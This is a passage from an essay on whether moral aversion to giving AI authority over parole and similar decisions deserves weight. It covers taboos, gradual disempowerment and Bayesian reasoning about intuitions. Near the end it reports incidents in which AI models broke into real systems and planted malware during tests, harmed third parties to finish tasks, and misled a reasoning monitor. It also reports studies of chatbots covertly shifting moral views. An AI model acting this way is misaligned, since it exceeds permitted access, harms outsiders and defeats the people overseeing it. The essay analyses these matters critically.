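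Enoch has the better argument about parole, provided that such a record exists. Public officials hold power for other people's benefit, so their own moral growth is a poor reason to make worse decisions. Hills's argument is stronger in private life, because a person who decides by herself whether to forgive her brother puts few strangers at risk. But understanding still matters on a parole board, because a prisoner who is denied parole has good reason to want an explanation from someone who understands it and could notice if it didn't fit his case. Enoch's argument supports deferring to an AI that recommends, and perhaps to one that decides, but the board would still need somebody who could give that explanation.

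### Whether AI adds a further unease

The dispute about moral deference applies just as much to human advisers. A board member who takes her bishop's word that mercy should come first also doesn't understand why, and she can't check the bishop's record any more easily than an AI's. If people were uneasy only about deference, they should be equally uneasy about both. But Myers and Everett found that people trusted the same advice less when it came from an AI, so AI seems to cause further unease.

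Part of the unease may be doubt about whether the AI would be right next time, which a long record could settle. Another part may concern what happens between two people when one defers to the other. A friend who gives moral advice takes on some responsibility for it. She may lie awake wondering whether she was right, and if she was wrong, the person she advised can be angry with her and she can apologise. An AI can produce an apology, but it isn't clear that this would count as someone apologising. This part of the unease has the same source as the argument for a judge who can feel the weight of the decision, and no improvement in the advice would remove it.

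Another difference between AI and the bishop is that he might mislead one parole board, while a single AI system could advise every board in the country at once. The boards would then all err in the same direction, and few people would still have enough practice at judging such cases to notice. The Cosmos Institute worries that a society in which everyone follows one decision rule becomes fragile, because it stops learning from people who try something different. This danger grows as the AI improves, since a better system attracts more users and gives them less reason to question it. The same danger would arise without AI if every parole board took its moral views from one bishop, and it would be smaller if the boards consulted several AIs that often disagreed.

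## The view that a taboo is useful even if the feeling is mistaken

Some people think a taboo would be the best protection against a series of sensible decisions that together produce an outcome society never wanted. On this view, it hardly matters whether the feeling behind the taboo is accurate. If every parole board in the country came to rely on the same excellent system, no single board would have acted unreasonably. Even if there is nothing wrong in itself with letting a machine decide who leaves prison, a society that recoiled from the idea might do better than one that judged each proposal on its merits.

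### Why a line can hold where judgment gives way

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Schelling (2005) asked why people refused to allow even very small nuclear weapons. One answer was that nobody could say where to stop after the first. People sometimes compared the first weapon to "one little drink" for a recovering alcoholic. One drink might do him no harm, but unless he abstains completely, he has to decide each evening how many is too many, just when he most wants another.

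A rule of "never" is also easy to observe and enforce, since nobody has to argue about whether a case is special. Whoever breaks it first faces consequences, because everyone can see who did it. A rule such as "use AI wherever it decides better" lacks these advantages, because almost any handover of authority can pass for a reasonable application of it.

Competition makes it harder still to judge each case on its merits. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to companies that don't, and that states will face similar pressure from their rivals. Humans could keep their formal authority but lose most of their influence, for example if politicians asked an AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes people losing control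 through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. A taboo could relieve this pressure by reducing the advantage of handing over authority. For example, a company that gained speed by obeying a machine might lose customers who found this disgraceful.

### Five years on a parole board

Imagine a parole board that hears 2,000 cases a year and starts to use an AI.

- In the first year, the AI estimates each prisoner's risk. The members still hear every case, and they make fewer mistakes than before.
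- In the second year, the AI recommends release or refusal. Hearings get shorter and the backlog disappears.
- In the third year, its decisions take effect unless a member objects within two weeks. Members now look closely at only 200 cases, and the state spends the savings on drug treatment for prisoners.
- In the fourth year, an audit finds that members who overrule the AI are usually wrong, so the legislature abolishes the veto.
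- In the fifth year, the board has no cases to hear, and the state dissolves it.

In the first year, the legislators would have rejected a proposal to replace the board with a machine, but they never voted on one. Each year they compared the new arrangement with the previous year's and found it better.

This is puzzling, because a series of real improvements ought to end in an improvement. The explanation is that the yearly audits checked only whether the decisions were good, and not whether the state could still recognise bad ones. Suppose that in the sixth year guards begin to record minor offences they used to ignore, and the AI responds by refusing parole to hundreds of harmless prisoners. The members would once have noticed within weeks, because they met the prisoners and knew what an ordinary record looked like, but now nobody is in a position to notice.

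A taboo on refusing parole without a human decision would have stopped the process in the third year, when nobody could have shown that the next step was harmful. It would also have deprived the prisoners of their drug treatment.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists accumulated delegation among the ways people could permanently lose control, but points out that dependence doesn't have to end like this. People often delegate decisions and keep the means to change the rules or take the authority back. The legislature could have paid a few members to go on hearing a random sample of cases. That would be better than a taboo if legislators kept paying for it through years when the sample turned up nothing wrong, but people who favor a taboo doubt that they would.

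### Two calls for a taboo

Hoel, a neuroscientist who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, wanted to make some AI research morally unthinkable. His essay *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, published by July 2021, takes its title from Frank Herbert's *Dune*. In the novel's history, humans overthrow their machines in a hundred-year war and adopt a commandment against making a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". "Butlerian" alludes to Samuel Butler, whose 1872 novel *Erewhon* describes a country that got rid of all machinery except what it had used for more than 271 years. The citizens reached that figure through a series of compromises, which shows that a clear rule can be quite arbitrary.

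Hoel thought that warnings about AI had failed because they relied on expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. If one person says that AI has a small chance of destroying humanity, another can reply that it has a small chance of saving humanity from something else, and neither can prove the other's estimate wrong. Hoel preferred a moral axiom. Most people would refuse to take a gamble that might cure one sick person but might kill everyone, however favorable the odds. He wanted them to respond in the same way to building "strong AI", which can reason and act as generally as a person. He called it an abomination and compared it with human-animal hybrids, which scientists could make but, he said, the international community agrees they shouldn't.

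Hoel doesn't think this feeling is mistaken. He believes building such minds would be wrong, partly because developers would create and destroy many deranged ones before they got it right. But he also recommends moral axioms because he expects them to work better than calculations, and he tells people who want a ban that they will need to "get religion".

Hoel's ban would do little to limit AI authority. He exempted self-driving cars and would have allowed specialised systems, so Louisiana could have kept its risk score, which is nothing like a mind, and given it the same power over hearings. One of his readers objected that work on the permitted systems would supply the parts for the forbidden ones. Something like this happened when companies developed today's far more general chatbots from models like GPT-3, a language model that Hoel did not yet count as strong AI.

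Schneider, in *A case for AI taboos*, focuses on everyday behavior. He begins with people who use AI constantly and insist that they are too careful to fall into its traps, though everyone around them can see that they aren't. Most people who run beside a swimming pool come to no harm, but people are poor judges of their own carefulness, so a culture forbids everyone to do it. He argues that taboos go further than the danger requires because they are "realistic about the frailty of human judgment". His main comparison is with idolatry. Religious traditions that feared people would worship their own creations sometimes banned all statues, even those nobody worshipped. The bans had drawbacks, but they also helped produce the tradition of Arabic calligraphy.

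Schneider proposes five taboos, though he isn't sure he would stand behind them all:

- Don't pass on an AI's raw output. Explain the idea in your own words.
- Don't ask for more attention than you are willing to give, for instance by having a bot turn a few points into a long document.
- Don't give bots names that resemble people's names.
- Don't promote a project until at least two humans are taking part in it.
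- Don't require workers or students to automate what they do.

The taboo on raw AI output is the one most relevant to AI authority. A parole board member who had to explain each refusal to the prisoner in her own words couldn't just pass on the AI's recommendation. She could still memorize the AI's explanation, but a few questions from the prisoner would probably reveal that she had.

Schneider thinks that breaking a taboo must carry a penalty, such as embarrassment, and acknowledges that people in the past enforced some taboos by stoning. He also remarks that the people who like taboos least often seem to need them most. That may be true of some heavy users of AI, but anyone defending a bad taboo could say the same to dismiss its critics.

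### The taboo on nuclear weapons

The main evidence that a taboo can restrain the use of a powerful technology comes from nuclear weapons. There was no such taboo at first. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) reports that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed soon after the Second World War approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as the shared belief that using these weapons first is wrong, which is different from non-use itself.

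American leaders tried to stop the taboo from forming. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear weapons and other weapons, and said that the government must somehow remove the taboo. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet.

Dulles had a point, because by the end of Eisenhower's presidency engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional ones, and it is hard to explain why using such a weapon against warships far from any city should be unthinkable. Schelling agreed that nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique. He considered the distinction a convention but still called it "an asset to be treasured". A person can therefore value a taboo without believing that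 it marks a deep moral difference.

Tannenwald found that several forces sustained the taboo. In 1950, 500 million people signed a communist-led organisation's petition to ban the bomb. Protests spread in the later 1950s as people learned that nuclear tests were scattering radioactive fallout and that scientists had found traces of it in milk. A United Nations commission had already defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include every nuclear weapon, however small. The Soviet Union, which relied less on nuclear weapons than the United States did, had an interest in making them shameful. Fear of retaliation and escalation also helped, particularly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

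Each year without nuclear war also made the next use harder to justify. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the weapons, and Schelling took him to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment they didn't want to lose. Luck also played a part. President Truman was troubled by what he had done to Japan and kept the bombs out of military hands, and Tannenwald thinks the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president first.

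Critics doubt that the aversion to using nuclear weapons is a taboo. The political scientist Scott Sagan prefers to call it a tradition, which countries follow out of prudence. In the survey experiment *Atomic Aversion*, Americans showed only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and were much more willing to use them when they would destroy an important target more effectively than conventional weapons. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. A majority gave priority to protecting American troops and winning the war, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion would be unlikely to restrain a president considering a nuclear attack.

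Tannenwald had already replied to Sagan that leaders spoke of a taboo and felt bound by it, even Eisenhower and Dulles, who didn't share it. The later surveys suggest that the public might set aside its revulsion if a nuclear weapon seemed useful enough, but they don't refute Tannenwald's point, because they concern ordinary Americans rather than officials.

*Atomic Aversion* also reports that people who opposed using nuclear weapons mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. The recovering alcoholic reasons the same way, so a bright line can influence people who feel no sense of sacrilege. But the line may be less durable without that feeling, because by Sagan's definitions a taboo is more robust than a tradition, which a single violation easily disrupts.

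The nuclear taboo is now under strain. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a count of 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, a brief from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes the taboo as "fast diminishing" because of such threats. Tannenwald adds that a generation knows the fears of the Cold War only from history books.

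### Where the comparison with AI fails

A government can go decades without a serious reason to use a nuclear weapon, but a parole board could find a use for AI every day, so keeping a taboo on AI authority would mean repeatedly giving up real benefits. If Americans' aversion to nuclear weapons weakens when the weapons are useful, an aversion to AI authority, which would be useful all the time, seems likely to weaken sooner.

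AI authority is also much harder to detect than a nuclear attack, which nobody can hide. A board member who copies the AI's recommendation signs the same form as a colleague who agonised over the case. Only eight countries had nuclear weapons when Tannenwald was writing, but there are far too many offices for anyone to watch. A country that uses nuclear weapons first risks retaliation, whereas a company that hands its decisions to AI first may gain an advantage. Nuclear weapons were also difficult to build, and they spread slowly, which gave the taboo time to become established.

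A taboo on obeying machines may in one respect be less fragile than the nuclear taboo, which Tannenwald considers fragile because a breach would be so public and the community of states is so small. The incest taboo survives many breaches because most people never commit incest and still condemn those who do. A taboo on obeying machines could likewise survive much secret deference, as long as people were ashamed of it.

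A taboo on giving machines the final say in law would be much easier to enforce than a taboo on following their advice, because formal authority is easier to see than deference. Anyone can read in Louisiana's law, for example, that a score determines who gets a parole hearing. Weapons are harder to check, because a drone may look the same whether or not a human controls it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) nonetheless suggests that countries might insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, even though machines would be faster and perhaps cheaper. Each side would then have a reason to watch the other.

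### The British prime minister's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, tried to draw a line for AI in general. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that humans must remain in control of the technology. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

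- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The principle is far less precise than a ban on using nuclear weapons first, even though it sounds absolute. Burnham didn't specify which decisions humans must make or what would count as losing control. It could therefore permit all four levels of authority, as could the public's wish for AI to be subservient.

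But the first guardrail, read strictly, may rule out systems that people already use. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute had just told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

Burnham's clearest target was AI that improves itself without any human direction, which he called a tipping point. But the approach to that point is gradual. Companies already use AI to develop new models, and Anthropic estimates that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August. Governments would have to choose a point between 26 and 100 percent, and any choice might look as arbitrary as Erewhon's 271 years.

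More precise rules may follow. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister describes his principles as the start of a conversation, and the institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. For now, the line is a political aim rather than a taboo. Burnham defended it by pointing to risks and didn't suggest that machine authority was wrong in itself. Johnson could appeal to 19 years in which countries had kept to the nuclear line, but Burnham has no such record. Schelling's observation about Dulles's attempts to declare nuclear weapons ordinary, that "saying so cannot make it so", could also apply to Burnham's line.

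### What a taboo would cost

An effective taboo forbids some things that do no harm. In the 1970s, someone proposed generating clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts reject the idea unanimously, without giving any argument. President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, which would have killed people while doing less damage to buildings, after opponents argued that it would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war.

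Defenders of the taboo can reply that harmless exceptions gradually weaken it, and that the world has managed well enough without these inventions. This reply is less convincing for AI because so many of its uses are harmless. A taboo on all AI in parole cases would forbid software that finds a prisoner's missing file. Defenders of an AI taboo therefore have good reason to keep it narrow, perhaps covering only final decisions to keep someone in prison.

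A taboo can also stop people from discussing what rules a forbidden practice would need. Schelling recalled that one response to questions about small nuclear weapons was that anyone who had to ask wouldn't understand the answer. If letting AI decide parole were equally unmentionable, few people would work out what right of appeal a prisoner should have, and a state that broke the taboo would have no tested safeguards to adopt. Governments did negotiate a test ban and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while the nuclear taboo was growing, but those talks were about restricting the weapons. It would be harder to negotiate rules for carrying out a practice that people believed should never happen.

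Taboos also resist correction. This is partly what makes them useful, since a taboo would soon disappear if people made an exception for every good argument. But people might go on refusing AI long after it had become trustworthy. Some taboos, such as the one on life insurance, have faded, but not on a schedule. A legislature could instead ban AI from refusing parole and set a date ten years later to review the ban. The rule would stay clear in the meantime, but its opponents would have ten years to prepare. Schelling warns that people who dislike a line may try to break it where little is at stake, so that it won't obstruct them later.

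A person can probably keep a taboo while believing that the feeling behind it is mistaken, though some people will doubt it. Similarly, a recovering alcoholic knows that a single drink isn't wicked but refuses it every time because he knows what would follow. It would be dishonest, though, to tell other people that machine judgment is a sacrilege without believing it, and they might abandon the taboo altogether when they found out.

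Finally, a taboo may lead to deaths where a machine decides better. Suppose that an AI in charge of a country's ambulances would save 20 more people a year than human dispatchers do, but that after the handover no human could take over if it failed, and a failure would kill 2,000 people. If the chance of a failure is 1 in 50 each year, failures would kill an average of 40 people a year, and the taboo would be worth keeping. If the chance is 1 in 500, failures would kill an average of 4 people a year, and the taboo would lead to five times as many deaths as it prevented.

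Nobody knows the real figures, which is why Hoel wanted an axiom instead of a calculation. But someone who defends the taboo only for its effects has to do the calculation, because she accepts that letting a machine decide isn't wrong in itself. She could reduce the number of deaths by letting the AI recommend where to send each ambulance. Most of the 20 people would live if the dispatchers nearly always took its advice, but the dispatchers would also have to keep thinking about each call, or they would lose the ability to take over.

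## How much weight the feeling deserves when deciding what AI may decide

A legislator who recoils from letting a machine decide parole could treat her aversion the way a doctor treats a positive test. The result doesn't prove that the patient is ill, and how much weight it deserves depends on how often healthy people also test positive. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo proposes treating moral intuitions this way. The aversion is a false positive when someone feels it about a handover of authority that is fine.

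### How the calculation works

Bayes' rule gives the weight of such evidence. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the legislator's odds that a particular handover is wrong before she considers her feeling. The likelihood ratio is the chance that she would feel the aversion if the handover were wrong, divided by the chance that she would feel it if the handover were fine. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds she should give after considering the feeling.

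The figures here are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the handover is wrong, or odds of 1 to 4.

| | Many false alarms | Few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of aversion if the handover is wrong | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of aversion if the handover is fine | 60% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 9 |
| Posterior odds | 1.5 to 4 | 9 to 4 |
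| Chance that the handover is wrong | 27% | 69% |

Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals are wrong and that a person recoils from 18 of those 20. If she also recoils from 48 of the 80 harmless proposals, only 18 of the 66 proposals she recoils from are wrong. If she recoils from just 8 of the harmless ones, 18 of 26 are wrong.

False alarms weaken an intuition as evidence more than misses do. In Yeo's example, someone is 50 percent confident in a claim and then has an intuition that it is true. If she would have that intuition in 90 percent of cases where the claim is true and 10 percent of cases where it is false, her confidence should rise to 90 percent. If a critic shows that she would have it in only half of the true cases, her confidence should drop to 83 percent. If the critic shows instead that she would have it in half of the false cases, her confidence should drop to 64 percent. Critics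 of the aversion to AI authority would therefore do better to show that people recoil from harmless uses than that they fail to recoil from harmful ones.

A completely successful debunking argument would make the two rates equal. The feeling would then carry no information, and the legislator should go back to an estimate of 20 percent rather than drop to zero.

### Why a large number of objectors may add little

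The feelings of different people count as separate pieces of evidence only if they arose independently. If ten people's feelings each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and arose independently, the legislator could multiply the ratios together and go from 20 percent to about 94 percent. But if all ten people absorbed the feeling from the same film, she should count it once, which takes her only to 27 percent.

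Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no weight to his opinion. Less slavish followers can also add nothing, because a second opinion adds weight only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. The philosopher Barnett argues that if we could predict with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief counts for only as much as one person's.

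*When experts disagree* (2006) replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can plausibly add evidence when they are good at choosing whom to follow, because a guru's large following is then some evidence that he is worth listening to. But people don't usually pick up a feeling about machines by looking for the best judge of machines to follow.

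The same reasoning applies to one person's reactions. A single attitude seems to underlie Americans' opposition to AI art, AI companions and legal AI, so someone's recoil from all three does not count as three independent warnings. Agreement would be stronger evidence among people whose feelings probably have different causes, such as former prisoners, victims of crime, retired judges and engineers who build these systems. If they all recoiled from a machine with the final say but not from one that gave advice, a shared film or news story would be a poor explanation.

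### Whether the feeling responds to what matters

Nobody can measure the two rates directly, because that would require a list of handovers that everyone knows to be right or wrong. An indirect test is to change something that ought to matter and see whether the feeling changes too. On most views, five things affect how much authority an AI should have: how reliable it is, whether people can reverse its decisions, whether someone is accountable for its mistakes, what its goals are, and who controls it.

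Evidence is mixed on whether greater reliability reduces resistance to AI. Public support for automation rose sharply when Friis and Riley asked about a better AI, and most people in one of Bigman and Gray's experiments chose a computer over a doctor once the computer clearly performed better. But a high success rate made no difference to people who judged the computer on its own. People who had moralized AI most were also still using it less 573 days later, when it had become much better.

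*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) provides newer evidence about reversibility. It analysed 2,156 written answers about how people would like AI to help with various tasks. Nearly half described AI carrying out work by itself, two thirds described it assisting or collaborating, and a quarter described both. Many respondents would let AI do much of a task but wanted to keep the important decisions or the final approval. One wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Requiring approval for major changes is sensible if those are the hardest to undo. However, respondents were describing the help they wanted, and they may not have thought other arrangements wrong.

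People also find an organization's use of AI less acceptable when they think it reduces accountability. But in Eriksson and colleagues' survey, judging the use unnatural lowered its acceptability more than twice as much as judging that it reduced accountability. Being unnatural isn't one of the five things that ought to matter, unless people use the word as shorthand for one of them.

An AI's aims seem to make some difference to how people react, since customers objected more to an insurer that trained its decision maker, human or machine, to maximize outcomes. But people also expect a more intelligent machine to care more about others. If that expectation made them more comfortable with the machine, their aversion would be fading for a bad reason, because a machine can become more intelligent without its aims improving.

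Researchers have learned least about whether people's aversion depends on who controls an AI system. An AI parole system would be more worrying if it were controlled by a governor who had promised to keep prisoners locked up than by an independent court, but none of these studies checked whether people's aversion would differ between the two.

How strong a feeling seems to the person who has it is therefore a poor guide to its value as evidence. Unease that shrinks when a state adds an appeal court and grows when it abolishes one is worth taking seriously, but unease that stays the same whether AI produces a picture, a risk estimate or a prison sentence is not, even if it is much stronger. For the public as a whole, the findings fit a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1 better than one close to 9.

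An absolutist could say that this test is biased against her, because it checks whether her aversion responds to things she considers irrelevant. If all that matters is whether a human decides, a feeling that ignored reliability could be accurate. This objection is fair, but her view implies a different test. Her aversion should increase with the AI's authority, and it should be just as strong when a human merely signs whatever the AI recommends as when the AI decides alone. That pattern would be some evidence for her view, even if no success rate ever changed how she felt.

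### When nobody feels alarmed

The absence of aversion is evidence too. Suppose people recoil from 90 percent of wrong handovers of authority to AI and 10 percent of harmless ones. If a legislator thinks a handover has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, feeling no aversion to it should lower her estimate to about 3 percent. But some handovers happen so gradually that people might recoil from only 30 percent of the wrong ones. In that case, feeling no aversion should lower her estimate only to about 16 percent.

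Everyday reliance on chatbots probably developed without an obvious moment for people to recoil, because nobody announced a handover. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes consulting AI as part of how many people now make decisions, including decisions about their health, money and legal problems. People who keep the final say may still not decide independently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which AI suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed even when they had final approval.

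Something similar happened on a real parole board. In December 2024 and May 2025, the Parole Board of Tasmania imposed conditions that barred Susan Neill-Fraser, who had served 13 years for murdering her partner, from publicly claiming to be innocent. *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that if she had broken these conditions, she could have had to serve her last seven years behind bars. The board had relied on a document from its secretary that cited nonexistent court cases, probably made up by an AI. In September 2026 the state conceded the point and a court declared the conditions invalid. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the review will cover unreliable AI material.

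The AI had no formal authority over Neill-Fraser, and the board members may not have known that anyone had used it. People can't feel averse to an AI's involvement if they don't know about it, so a rule based on aversion would have let this document through, even though it would have kept an AI judge out of Tasmania.

### Feelings that an AI can change

The feeling is also less useful as evidence if AI can alter it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a judge taking a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and, without saying so, tried to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below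 5. In the other half, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

After the persuasive conversations, the high ratings fell from an average of about 7.5 to 7.0, and the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4. The changes lasted among the 47 people who answered again two weeks later, whose averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings hardly moved after the harmless chats. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people hadn't noticed the persuasion. The persuasion had a weaker and less consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts.

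The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but perhaps discussing the act with anyone for five minutes would have made their ratings more moderate. Teng and colleagues compared these ratings with ratings of acts that people had not discussed, which rules out ordinary drift but not this explanation. A chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side would be a better comparison. The study also used acts that people on average rate near the middle, where ratings have the most room to move, and none of the acts involved giving authority to an AI.

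Hidden persuasion may be much weaker in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues think the hidden arguments had so little effect because the chatbot rarely had a chance to make them, and 40 percent of these users never had a conversation in which it mentioned the subject. But a legislator who asks a chatbot whether AI should decide parole has already raised the subject.

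Suppose that chatbots reset half of the population's feelings at random, leaving half of those people averse and half comfortable, whether or not the handover is wrong. The rates of aversion then become 70 percent if the handover is wrong and 30 percent if it isn't, instead of 90 and 10. A legislator who started out 20 percent confident that the handover is wrong should rise to only 37 percent after feeling the aversion, instead of 69. One who felt nothing should drop to 10 percent, instead of 3. Both the feeling and its absence are weaker evidence because a chatbot could have produced either.

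Chatbots might mostly push people toward comfort with AI, since the companies that sell it gain from that comfort. If chatbots talked half of all averse people out of their aversion and never created any, comfort would become poor evidence that a handover was fine, but the remaining aversion would be as strong evidence against it as before. A chatbot trained to frighten people about AI would instead weaken aversion as evidence and leave the weight of comfort unchanged.

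A state could protect this evidence by asking people how they feel before they use a system. Disclosure may also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK in which a chatbot was less persuasive when participants knew it was trying to persuade them.

### Reasons that need no taboo

Some of the best reasons to limit AI authority today don't depend on moral aversion. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's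 database.

Anthropic identified two faults. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a task. The company's checks before release had not revealed anything this serious.

A parole system would have no reason to hack anyone, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But a model that interprets evidence in whatever way lets it finish its task would be dangerous on a parole board with a backlog. It could also be hard to supervise. Anthropic found that its live safeguards would have blocked the worst incident, but a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed it, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that AI systems with the wrong objectives could also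 sway the people who audit them.

Unlike a taboo, this objection weakens as the evidence improves. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. Someone who worries only about recklessness should worry a little less about the newer models, though 30 percent is still far too high and a simulation may not predict real behavior. That person should worry even less if the rate fell close to zero and outside investigators confirmed it. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents.

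An objector would need evidence that somebody could check. Michigan planned to begin testing a new system for setting prisoners' security levels on 1 December 2026, and officials expect it to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately. But they didn't explain in their announcement how they calculated that figure, according to *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026). Until they do, the objector has little reason to change her mind.

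Some ordinary objections would remain even if AI behaved better. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* argues that we give senior professionals discretion partly because they are skilled and partly because they can be sued, fired or struck off. An AI with a flawless record would still lack that accountability. But the objection would be much weaker if a law made the AI's developer or a named official liable for its mistakes.

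### The parole board, level by level

A legislator who weighs these reasons and then adds her aversion may count the same worry twice. Suppose she starts out 20 percent confident that a handover is wrong, then learns that nobody would answer for the AI's mistakes. If she gives that fact a likelihood ratio of 3, her confidence rises to 43 percent. If she then gives her aversion a ratio of 9, it rises to 87 percent. But she may recoil mainly because nobody is accountable. Among handovers that lack accountability, she might feel the aversion toward about 90 percent of the wrong ones and 75 percent of the fine ones. The ratio for her aversion is then only 1.2, which should raise her confidence from 43 to 47 percent.

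If the feeling only follows from a reason she has already counted, it adds nothing, just as a guru's follower adds nothing to the guru's opinion. To find out how much of the feeling is independent of that reason, she can imagine that the state has fixed the problem and see whether she still recoils. She should also check whether she chose her starting point of 20 percent partly because the idea felt wrong. If so, she has already counted the feeling once. Critics of the aversion can also double-count. Yeo warns against treating an intuition's evolutionary origin and its immediate psychological cause as two separate reasons to distrust it.

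If the AI only informs the parole board, the aversion adds almost no reason to object. The state can compare the forecasts with what released prisoners go on to do. The members still judge the prisoner and answer for their decision, and he can appeal as before. A risk estimate may even help him. According to Louisiana State University, a low TIGER score supported the 2016 release of Andrew Hundley, who had been sentenced at 15 to life without parole for murder. The made-up court cases in Tasmania suggest that too little alarm is the bigger danger when AI only informs a decision.

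When the AI makes a recommendation, a human judges the prisoner's case only if the members really consider it. The state can check this by recording how long they spend on each file, how often they depart from the recommendation and whether they can explain a refusal in their own words. A member's unease is a useful reason to check, but it adds little once the state has these records, which are better evidence of the same problem.

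The aversion could matter most when the AI decides subject to human veto. A prisoner may stay in prison because nobody acted, and it is debatable whether a veto that members rarely use gives him a human judge or makes anyone responsible. Suppose that after weighing these concerns, the legislator sees a 45 percent chance that letting the AI issue refusals would be wrong, and she would reject the proposal at 50 percent. If what remains of her aversion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it raises her estimate to 55 percent and changes her vote. It would not change her vote if she had started at 20 percent. It also gives her no reason to oppose automatic releases unless she recoils from those too.

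People probably feel the strongest aversion to an AI that makes final parole decisions, but the feeling may add less to the case against such an AI than to the case against one whose decisions people can veto. If no board member can reverse a refusal, the prisoner loses his claim to have a human judge his case, and he may have no effective appeal and nobody to hold responsible. Anyone who accepts these reasons already has enough to reject the proposal, and counting the aversion as well would mostly count the same reasons twice.

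Suppose a state dealt with all these concerns. Its AI had outperformed the board for ten years, a human court heard appeals, a named official was liable for mistakes, and each prisoner could choose the board instead. Some people would still recoil, and their aversion would not repeat concerns the legislator had already counted. If the legislator otherwise saw a 5 percent chance that the handover was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise it to about 7 percent. That is too little to justify keeping harmless people in prison, but it is a reason to start with a few cases and ask the people who recoil what they think is missing. If they could name it, the legislator could weigh it separately, and would have to give the feeling correspondingly less weight.
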